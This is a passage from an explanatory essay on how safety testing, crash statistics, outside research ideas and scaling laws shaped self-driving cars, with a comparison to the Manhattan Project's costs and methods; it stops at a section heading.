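Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, or 600 miles a day each, would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Real taxis drive less because they have to charge and wait for customers. At 150 miles a day each, 100 cars would need 50 years and 4,000 cars about 15 months.

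This version of the test requires the fewest miles because it allows no deaths. If one person dies, the cars must drive 435 million miles, and if two die, about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that self-driving cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

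Other estimates vary because researchers ask different questions. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites 5 billion miles from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, but criticizes such figures for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The number of miles needed depends even more on how much safer the cars are. If driverless cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers do, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer.

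In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, a reliability researcher made a different objection, that Kalra and Paddock reason as if nobody knew anything about the car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so the miles only have to add to existing confidence. This is a fair point, but most of the earlier evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the rides, and outsiders can check a crash count much more easily.

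### Why not just pay for the miles?

Driving 275 million test miles would have been fairly cheap. At 25 miles an hour, it would have taken 11 million hours. At $30 an hour, the safety drivers' wages would have come to $330 million, less than a tenth of what Waymo had spent by 2020.

But a safety driver takes over when a crash looks likely, so the engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done. Testing without a safety driver avoids this problem, but the public carries the risk. In practice, a company can collect hundreds of millions of miles without safety drivers only after its cars are good enough to carry passengers on their own. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo's cars now drive that far in less than three days because they are running a taxi service.

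Simulation avoids some of this problem. Kalra and Paddock recommended it, along with tests of chosen scenarios and small pilot services. Even when an event happens only once in 100 million miles, engineers can simulate it thousands of times overnight, changing the speeds and distances each time. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

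Money speeds up this kind of work a great deal because it buys computers, engineers and recordings of strange events. But somebody must first have seen the event or thought of it. The Chandler crashes were all ones that human drivers had already had, and engineers could replay such crashes for years without finding the mistakes that software makes and a person wouldn't. In 2023, for example, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the street because it was trying to pull over safely.

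A company can hire people to imagine disasters, which probably helps. But twice as many people won't imagine twice as many disasters, because they tend to think of the same ones. Companies discover the rest only by driving the cars, which is why they want to drive so many miles.

### How safe are the cars now?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers collected the crash reports that self-driving companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

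Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries.

The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable. Crashes with injuries are reported more reliably, and by Waymo's own figures its rate of those in San Francisco was 90 percent lower than human drivers'.

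Waymo's figures are newer and cover far more miles. In 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that the study found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company has since used the same method for the 271.3 million miles it had driven by June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance, whoever was at fault.

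| Type of crash with injuries | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and they have fallen much less than other kinds. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo from behind. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers do, but are hit from behind only 40 percent less often than human-driven cars. In an earlier review of Waymo's most serious crashes, Understanding AI counted 24 in which another vehicle had hit a stationary Waymo. If the remaining crashes are mostly other people's mistakes, Waymo will find it hard to cut them by another factor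 of ten, however much it spends.

### What the critics object to

Waymo publishes the larger numbers itself, and some of its choices in calculating them favour its cars. For example, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 percent fewer. The adjustment is reasonable, and the IIHS result of 81 percent is close to Waymo's, so the company's choices don't seem to be creating the advantage.

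Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car should cause fewer injuries even if it crashes as often, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that its crashes in which an airbag goes off in any vehicle have also fallen by 82 percent, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. That is a good answer, because if empty seats explained the drop in injuries, injuries would have fallen much further than airbag crashes.

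Others think the average human is too low a bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A Streetsblog USA headline called the human standard "way too low". Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, compared claims from 25 million Waymo miles with claims against cars built from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Drunk driving is harder to remove from the comparison because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive, but a rough calculation is possible for serious crashes. By Waymo's count, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, and its own cars had three. Alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Removing 41 percent of the 58 leaves about 34, still more than ten times the number for Waymo's cars.

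The strongest objection to Waymo's comparison is that it covers only some of the places people drive. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles and where California has now stopped it from driving without a human, and it includes no city with much snow. Analysts also complain that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities it has chosen, but weak evidence that it is safer anywhere else.

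They are also not evidence about other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but IIHS found that the others don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS results, warns that reading crash reports one by one won't be practical as fleets grow.

### Has a bigger fleet solved the testing problem?

Waymo has driven far enough to show that its cars are better than people at avoiding injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20 percent advantage. Waymo has driven much further than that, and its advantage is about 80 percent.

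Waymo's fleet has driven almost enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. It passed 275 million miles in early July 2026 and must have driven more than 350 million by now. But at least one crash involving its cars was fatal. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in another car. The American death rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one raises the distance needed to at least 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately. If its cars are about 80 percent safer, it could probably show some time in 2027 that they have a lower death rate than human drivers.

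Bryan Reimer's warning about changing software still applies, because older versions drove most of these miles. Waymo now has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update raised that rate by 50 percent, the company would need about ten weeks of driving to have a good chance of noticing from injuries alone. Serious crashes happen about once every 90 million miles, or twice a year, so Waymo could run a much worse version for years without being able to tell from those crashes. It has to rely on simulation and on smaller warning signs, such as hard braking, and critics can't see those.

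A large fleet has therefore reduced the testing problem but not solved it. It also came too late to shorten the wait for the first service, because Waymo could run thousands of cars only after people were willing to let the first few hundred drive alone. With more money, Waymo could have built more cars sooner, but they would have needed safety drivers.

### Trust after a crash

More miles also mean more crashes for people to read about. In Los Angeles, the number of Waymo crashes tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars and each drives 150 miles a day, they will have about two injury crashes a day, even at today's low rate.

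In March, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days, but people don't see the crashes that were prevented. After the July crash in Los Angeles, a local news site ran the headline *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026), though Waymo said the other car had swerved into its car's path. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that people protested in late 2025 after Waymo cars killed animals, including a dog, in San Francisco, and that a city supervisor called for residents to vote on driverless cars.

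Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. The security expert Bruce Schneier presented both sides in *AI vs. Human Drivers* in December 2025. He quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the cars to a drug that works so well that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone, and a critic who says regulators would halt any drug trial with so many deaths.

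The critic's comparison to a drug trial is weak, because doctors judge a trial by whether patients who take the drug do worse than those who don't, and by that standard Waymo's results are a reason to continue. But the pedestrians in San Francisco, unlike patients in a trial, didn't agree to take part. Their objection doesn't depend on the crash rate, so another 100 million safe miles may not answer it.

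Spending more also doesn't make regulators trust a company sooner. After the 2023 crash, GM was still prepared to spend more than a billion dollars a year on Cruise, but that couldn't get the company's California permits back.

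## Did money or new ideas bring the later gains?

Most of the ideas that changed driving software after the 2007 race came from people who weren't working on cars. Self-driving budgets paid for adapting those ideas to driving. More recently, that money has also bought improvement fairly directly, through larger models and more recorded driving.

### What car money built itself

Boss, the Carnegie Mellon car that won in 2007, ran on hand-written software. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* describes how it tracked other vehicles with lasers, radars and cameras and located itself on a stored model of the road. One program chose which streets to take, another decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and a third picked the exact path. Engineers call this a modular system because they build perception, prediction and planning as separate parts.

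This method clearly came from money spent on self-driving cars. DARPA ran the contest, and the team's technical paper, *Tartan Racing*, lists engineers from General Motors, Caterpillar and the parts maker Continental as well as the university. Google later added maps that showed the car every lane in advance, and Waymo still uses such maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company's engineers treat the maps as a kind of memory, so the onboard computer can concentrate on whatever has changed, such as a detour.

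Hand-written rules work badly for vision because people can't explain how they recognise a road. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a highway bridge near their office in New Jersey. They think a car following such rules could cross the smooth part but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repair crews had repeatedly patched the surface.

### Two graphics cards in Toronto

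The solution came from the University of Toronto, where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a large neural network to name the objects in 1.3 million photographs. The network, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), made considerably fewer mistakes than any earlier program. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and no car company had paid for the work.

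Google's car engineers were among the first to benefit. They worked with Google Brain, the company's general AI laboratory, to apply the same kind of network to spotting pedestrians. The error rate fell a hundredfold within months, according to Waymo's *Google I/O Recap* (2018). Dmitri Dolgov recalled in Waymo's *EmTech Digital Recap* (2019) that Google was then arguably the only company investing heavily in both self-driving cars and modern machine learning.

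A hundredfold cut in errors adds two nines of reliability, and Karpathy's team at Tesla needed about five years to add two or three. But he was counting the reliability of the whole system, which also has to decide how to respond to the pedestrians it detects. Google had improved only one part of such a system, pedestrian detection, on a test it hasn't published.

This is the clearest case of a missing input in the history of self-driving. Doubling the budget of Google's car project in 2010 would not have made the Toronto network appear any earlier than 2012.

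### Traffic as a conversation

Predicting what other road users will do next also improved, thanks to work on translation. In 2017 Google researchers developed the transformer, a neural network that weighs every word in a passage against the others, for translating between languages. Waymo's researchers adapted it to traffic. Their 2023 model, MotionLM, divides each road user's path into short steps from a fixed list, much as a language model divides text into words. It then predicts a cyclist's next step the way a language model predicts the next word, taking into account what other road users have just done.

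Google paid for the transformer through its language research, and Waymo paid to adapt it to driving. Adapting it was a real contribution, since there was no obvious reason to model a left turn like a sentence. It also required a large store of recorded traffic for the model to learn from.

### An old idea that waited for better chips

In end-to-end learning, engineers replace all the separate parts with a single neural network, which they train to go from sensor data to driving actions. The idea is older than either of these, and it did come from a vehicle project.

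*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small network that used a coarse camera image and laser distances to choose how sharply to steer. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. It then drove Carnegie Mellon's Navlab van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus at half a metre per second. The training took half an hour, whereas his colleagues had spent many months writing and tuning programs that did about as well. The Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and DARPA all helped fund the work. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) reported that the network could learn to steer in under five minutes by watching a human driver.

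DARPA came back to the idea in 2003, when it funded a six-month project with a radio-controlled car half a metre long. The car learned from a person steering it, and could get through tens of metres of a cluttered building site. It also tended to drive towards a low sun. As far as Bojarski and colleagues know, machine learning played little or no part in the desert race the following year.

Two engineers from that project, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined the chip maker NVIDIA in 2015 and tried again with far faster chips. They collected their first pictures with consumer video cameras attached to a car's bonnet with suction cups. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) reported in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that one network could learn to steer from a single front camera by copying only the human driver's steering angle. By 2020 their system could steer an average of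 about 500 km on highways before a person had to take over.

The driving system was still fragile. Before a trade show in Las Vegas, the team trained the car on the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and when the sun came out, it drove worse. They had to retrain it on the spot.

Tesla switched its city driving to this approach in early 2024, telling customers that one network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of code. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, a Tesla engineer describes the idea to him as "like ChatGPT, but for cars". Two Cambridge researchers founded Wayve in 2017 to build end-to-end driving systems, and investors led by SoftBank put more than $1 billion into it in 2024.

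Waymo has only partly adopted end-to-end learning. It trains its large driving model as a whole, so errors in the final path can be used to correct the parts that process camera and laser data. But the model also produces an explicit list of objects and lanes, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), and a separate system checks each planned path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety standard.

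Waymo has an interest in saying so, because high standards favour the company with the longest record. Waymo also hasn't published the tests behind the claim. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to prove Waymo wrong.

Part of Waymo's model comes from Google's language research too. Waymo trained one component with Gemini, Google's general AI model, so it could interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this component can prompt the car to turn around.

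### What the companies did with other people's ideas

Large budgets may still have mattered because, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, a firm's own research maintains its ability to use other people's ideas. Dolgov pointed out that a system that already drives well produces training data for its replacement and gives engineers a baseline for judging the new system.

A rich company could also hire the people who had the ideas. Alex Krizhevsky, who built the Toronto network, went on to work at Google and Waymo. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network to copy expert drivers from 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. Even with that much data, the network sometimes got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

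Small mistakes took the car into positions no expert had ever been in, so the network had no example to copy. The researchers created examples by shifting recorded paths sideways by up to half a metre, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and adding a path back to where the driver had been going. They also penalised the network for collisions and for leaving the road. With these changes, the network drove a real car. Pomerleau had warned in 1989 that a network must be shown how to recover from mistakes, but Waymo's engineers worked out how to do this for city traffic.

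Waymo also worked with DeepMind, another Google laboratory, on a training method that cut false alarms in recognising pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 24 percent and halved the computation, according to VentureBeat's *Waymo's AI uses vectors to predict pedestrian, cyclist, and driver behavior*. Waymo has in turn published more than 400,000 short driving scenes, which university researchers now use for their own experiments.

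Like the standby team in the simple model, these cases are a stronger argument for a capable team than for an enormous budget. Google's car project made its hundredfold improvement while spending a fraction of what it spent later. After 2015, Uber had engineers, test cars and the same published papers, but its cars still fell far behind.

The newer ideas also came too late to explain some of the gains. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, three years before MotionLM, so large driving models can't have helped it get there, though neural networks for perception probably did. Large driving models may have helped it expand from one suburb to fifteen cities. Tesla is better evidence that a new idea mattered. It missed its own target dates for years with the older software, then removed its staff from some cars within about two and a half years of switching to the new method. But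 it was also buying far more computers at the time, so its record doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the money.

### What a scaling law predicts

The money spent on computers has become easier to judge because of another idea from outside. Researchers at Baidu noticed in 2017 that the errors of networks for translation, speech and images fell in a regular way as the training data grew. In 2020 OpenAI measured the same regularity in language models. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and it usually takes the form of a power law:

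error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers find by experiment. In a power law, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same fraction.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that the first training run costs $1 million and that every tenfold increase in spending cuts the error by 20 percent. The last column assumes that 40 points of the error can never be eliminated.

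| Cost of training | Error, simple power law | Error, with a floor of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 80 | 88 |
| $100 million | 64 | 78 |
| $1 billion | 51 | 71 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one before and reduces the error by less. Halving the error takes about 1,300 times as much computation under the simple law and about 100 million times as much with the floor, where no amount of computation can bring the error below 40. A buyer who has seen only the first two rows will struggle to tell which column the real system follows.

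### Waymo's measurement

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether driving follows such a law. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's trained staff, covering 5.6 million miles. At $30 an hour, the drivers' wages would come to about $13 million, a tiny fraction of the billions Waymo has spent.

The models received a description of the road, the traffic lights, and where each road user had been for the last five seconds, rather than camera images. From this they predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The error measured how badly they predicted each small movement.

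The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They divided the models among seven computation budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. Within each budget, they could train a big model on fewer examples or a small one on more, and they looked for the size that gave the lowest error.

The lowest error fell as a power of the computation, *C*. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples to *C*^0.44. A company with ten times the computation should therefore make its model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers write that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data because 0.63 is roughly 1.5 times 0.44.

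The best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation. The researchers suspect most recorded driving is uneventful, so training requires a lot of it to include the less common situations. They also think driving requires less stored knowledge than language. A small model can run quickly on the car's computer, but it makes data relatively more important.

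Waymo can collect data faster than ever. By June 2026 its driverless cars were driving as many miles in ten days as the whole study contained. A model can't learn to drive better than those cars just by copying them, but the cars also record other road users. In the study, a model learned about as much from ten miles of watching other road users as from two or three miles of expert driving.

The researchers then tested the models in simulated traffic. They gave each one a route, ran it through 30-second scenes and counted the failures. Models trained with more computation had fewer failures. This was good news for Waymo, because earlier researchers had often found that a model could predict paths better without driving any better.

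But a failure could mean that the model caused a collision or that it ended up well ahead of or behind the human driver. A car that waits too long at an empty junction counts the same as one that crashes. The curve therefore shows that larger models drive more like people, but not how much safer they are. The researchers also warn that their budgets covered too small a range to prove a power law for driving performance.

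Their error curve also flattened towards a minimum. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because people are partly unpredictable, or because the data was limited and the scene descriptions were too simple. The difference matters to anyone paying for more computation, because only the second problem can be fixed.

Waymo's announcement of the study, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), was much less careful. It claimed that developers could "begin to know with certainty" that improving and enlarging their data and models would improve performance. It also claimed the results suggested that real-world driving could improve in this way, though the study included no tests on real roads. The robotics blog It Can Think took up the message in *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up*, calling the law "a clear, scalable route forward".

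### NVIDIA's less cheerful result

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler system at NVIDIA that learned directly from camera images. They trained it on sets of recorded driving that doubled in size from 16 hours to 8,192. For each set, they measured the distance between where the system predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the human driver had gone. They then estimated how much more recorded driving it would take to improve on the results from the largest set.

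| Improvement in predicted position | Extra driving needed | Drivers' wages at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4,000 hours | $120,000 |
| 3 percent | 29,000 hours | $870,000 |
| 5 percent | 273,000 hours | $8.2 million |

The cost in the last row would use up all the money comma.ai has ever raised, though comma.ai doesn't pay its customers for their driving. For Waymo, it would be a small expense.

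Even these estimates are probably too low. When the researchers fitted their formula to the sets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an accuracy that took 8,192. For turns it predicted 2,789 hours, so a budget based on the formula would have paid for about a third of the driving required.

A bigger model helped much more than extra driving data. When the researchers raised the model from 18.4 million parameters to 31.5 million, it matched the smaller model's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 percent less than the smaller model had used. This agrees with Waymo's finding that the model and the data have to grow together, and it suggests that some of the diminishing returns came from a model that was too small.

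The two studies' results conflict on simulated driving. NVIDIA's models drove two highway routes with little traffic, and the researchers measured how far they got before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours of driving, then levelled off at about a kilometre. Thirty-two times as much data didn't help, nor did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

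There are several likely reasons for the difference. Waymo's researchers had about 55 times as much driving data, and gave their models a tidy description of the scene instead of raw pictures. Waymo's models also considered 128 possible paths every tenth of a second and picked one. NVIDIA's system only copied human drivers, so it probably suffered from the problem Pomerleau described in 1989, where small errors carry the car into situations missing from its training data. Naumann and colleagues suggest training the system to recover from such errors. If they are right, their curve shows the limit of one training method, not of driving data in general.

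### Newer studies

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for these limits in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained models on Waymo's published scenes and examined how the models represented nearby vehicles internally. Performance followed a curved power law and levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. At nine seconds a scene, that is only 50 hours of driving, so the study can't show what a company with half a million hours would find.

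The researchers' analysis of how the models work is more useful. Models trained on more data learned to ignore distant cars that didn't matter. But just before a near-collision, the models often failed to predict the dangerous vehicle's movement in time. When the researchers corrected the prediction by hand, the planned path became safer. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made the task easier, so they were partly relying on traffic cues rather than an understanding of the road.

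A company can get more from its data by choosing it well. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, another NVIDIA project, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted recordings by city. They ran small trials to estimate how quickly each city's recordings improved the driving, then kept adding recordings from whichever city they expected to help most. Their method matched the performance of other selection methods with up to 82 percent fewer extra recordings. They assume that the benefit of adding recordings from any one city levels off, so at some point another hour from Las Vegas improves the driving less than an hour from Pittsburgh.

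Others are trying to replace some of the real driving. *SimScale* (2025) presents a method for training on simulated camera views and cites earlier work in which gains shrank as real driving logs grew from thousands to millions. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) extends scaling laws to models that generate driving videos, to help developers decide how to spend a data budget.

### What a company can plan with

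A scaling law describes a measured pattern but doesn't explain why a method works. Relying on one is like measuring some small bridges and assuming that the pattern continues, whereas an engineer with a theory of materials can calculate that a new kind of bridge will stand before anyone has built one. The pattern may stop without warning, and engineers can't use the law to find a better design.

Even so, the curve makes the results of spending easier to predict. A company that knows its curve can estimate how much ten times the computation will improve performance, compare that with the cost of more driving, and decide whether either is worth it. Before 2012 Google had no such curve for hand-written rules, and hiring twice as many programmers might have achieved nothing. Chip makers planned in much the same way using Moore's law, which nobody had derived from theory either.

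For driverless cars, though, the curves are a poor measure of progress on dangerous scenes. They track average error, and about 92 percent of NVIDIA's data was ordinary lane-keeping. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is dangerous, and a model's error there is ten times its usual size. Those scenes would make up about 0.01 percent of the total error, so the model could halve its average error without getting any better at them.

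Neither Waymo nor NVIDIA has published a curve relating computation to injuries or requests for help on real roads. Waymo's rate of remote help in California didn't improve between spring and summer 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how much computation it added in between.

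## Did known theory make the atomic bomb and the Moon landing a matter of money?

People who want a government to spend heavily on a new technology often ask for another Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb, or another Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina think the bomb is a bad model for most problems. They were responding to calls for a crash programme in artificial intelligence, but their argument applies to any technology whose principles nobody yet understands.

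They argue that the money worked because the science came first. By 1942 physicists had studied the atom for about half a century and had little nuclear physics left to do. The goal was also sharply defined. The project had to get enough atoms of the right kind and pack them closely enough to explode, and nobody who saw the first test could doubt the result. It also helped that many of the best physicists had fled from Europe to America, that money was nearly unlimited, and that everyone feared Hitler would get the bomb first. They conclude that a crash programme is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown.

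This account has the order of events right, but it overstates how settled the bomb and the Moon rocket were. Both projects ran into problems that no theory had solved, and overcame them by spending money.

### What physicists knew by 1942

The decisive knowledge for the bomb was very recent. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's history, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, in 1932. The next year the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which a nucleus hit by a neutron releases more than one neutron, so the process can sustain itself. But Szilard didn't know of a nucleus that would do this.

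Szilard's idea then went nowhere for five years, according to *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, an investor's essay from Bain Capital Ventures. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found to their surprise that neutrons split uranium nuclei in two. This process, fission, was what Szilard's idea had lacked. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it, so more money for nuclear chemistry might have led to the discovery sooner. But nobody knew then that uranium was the element to study.

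The New Atlantis' *The Science Before the War* traces the bomb back to Einstein's 1905 papers. It quotes Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, crediting the wartime inventions to a "large backlog of scientific data" from earlier years.

Once physicists knew about fission, they could work out with simple arithmetic how fast a chain reaction would grow. If each split nucleus splits two more, 80 rounds of doubling give 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The 80 rounds take less than a millionth of a second. By March 1940 American researchers had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one in 140 atoms of natural uranium. In early 1941 a team at Berkeley identified plutonium, a new element that splits even more readily and that a reactor can make from ordinary uranium.

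Physicists were much less sure how much of either metal they needed. In July 1941 a British committee put the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, at ten kilograms. That November an American committee put it between two and 100 kilograms. In the summer of 1942 theorists at Berkeley doubled their estimate of how much material a bomb would need, and in July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much as previously estimated.

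On 1 December 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant, although no one had yet made a chain reaction. Fermi's team achieved the first one the next day, in a racket court in Chicago, at a power of half a watt.

### Two billion dollars, mostly for factories

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending up to the end of 1945, which came to $1.89 billion.

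| What the money paid for | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | $512 million | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford reactors and chemical plants (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge | $156 million | 8% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
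| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $107 million | 6% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that histories of the bomb focus on Los Alamos, which received 4 percent of the money, while about 80 percent went to producing uranium and plutonium. This supports Martin and Halina, since most of the money went to factories whose planners all understood their purpose.

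The planners still badly underestimated the cost. In November 1941, the American committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the three plants that did it cost about $1 billion. According to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), Bush guessed in December 1942 that the whole project would cost $400 million, a fifth of the final figure. Roosevelt's officials kept the project secret from nearly all of Congress, so few people could object as the cost grew.

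The bomb project's leaders were much better at predicting dates. In December 1942 Bush thought that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test was on 16 July that year. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Bush had been less accurate in early 1942, when he hoped for a bomb in 1944. But the project's mistakes mostly added expense rather than years of delay, while the self-driving companies' mistakes added both.

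### Several bets on the same metal

Uranium-235 and the common uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in mass by about 1 percent, so separating them is extremely slow. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends the path of the lighter atoms slightly more. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. In gaseous diffusion, the lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier a little more readily, so engineers pump the gas through one barrier after another. A centrifuge spins the gas and draws off the lighter part from the middle. A reactor avoids the problem by making a different metal, plutonium.

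In May 1942 the scientists in charge couldn't tell which of these four methods was best, so they recommended pushing all of them towards production. This was the parallel strategy that Nelson later analysed, but on a far more expensive scale. Nelson's air force tests cheap prototypes and then builds one aircraft. That November Groves's committees cancelled the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking its parts, and took the other three straight to full size without a pilot plant. (Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Groves was probably still right, because he needed a method that would work within three years.)

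The full-sized plants had problems that pilot plants would have revealed. The first electromagnetic units shorted out and leaked, and Groves shut them down in December 1943. The gaseous diffusion plant, the most expensive of all, had no usable barrier in the spring of 1944.

That April Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to a fifth method. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was separating uranium in tall columns that were hot on one side and cold on the other. The project's advisers had earlier decided this would take too long. Groves now gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 columns, about 20 times as many as Abelson had.

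None of these plants could enrich enough uranium alone in time, so the engineers combined them. The thermal and gaseous diffusion plants raised the share of uranium-235 a little, and the electromagnetic plant did the rest of the enrichment. An electromagnetic plant produces roughly twice as much in a day if its raw material is twice as rich in uranium-235. Nelson's losing prototypes have no use after the winner appears, but here each partly successful method made the others more useful.

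Self-driving companies could not combine their partial successes. Uber's cars could drive about 13 miles without help in 2018 and Waymo's could drive 5,600, but Waymo could not have used Uber's software to go 13 miles farther. Uber's engineers could move to another company, but its software was too unreliable for another company to build on.

### What theory missed in 1944

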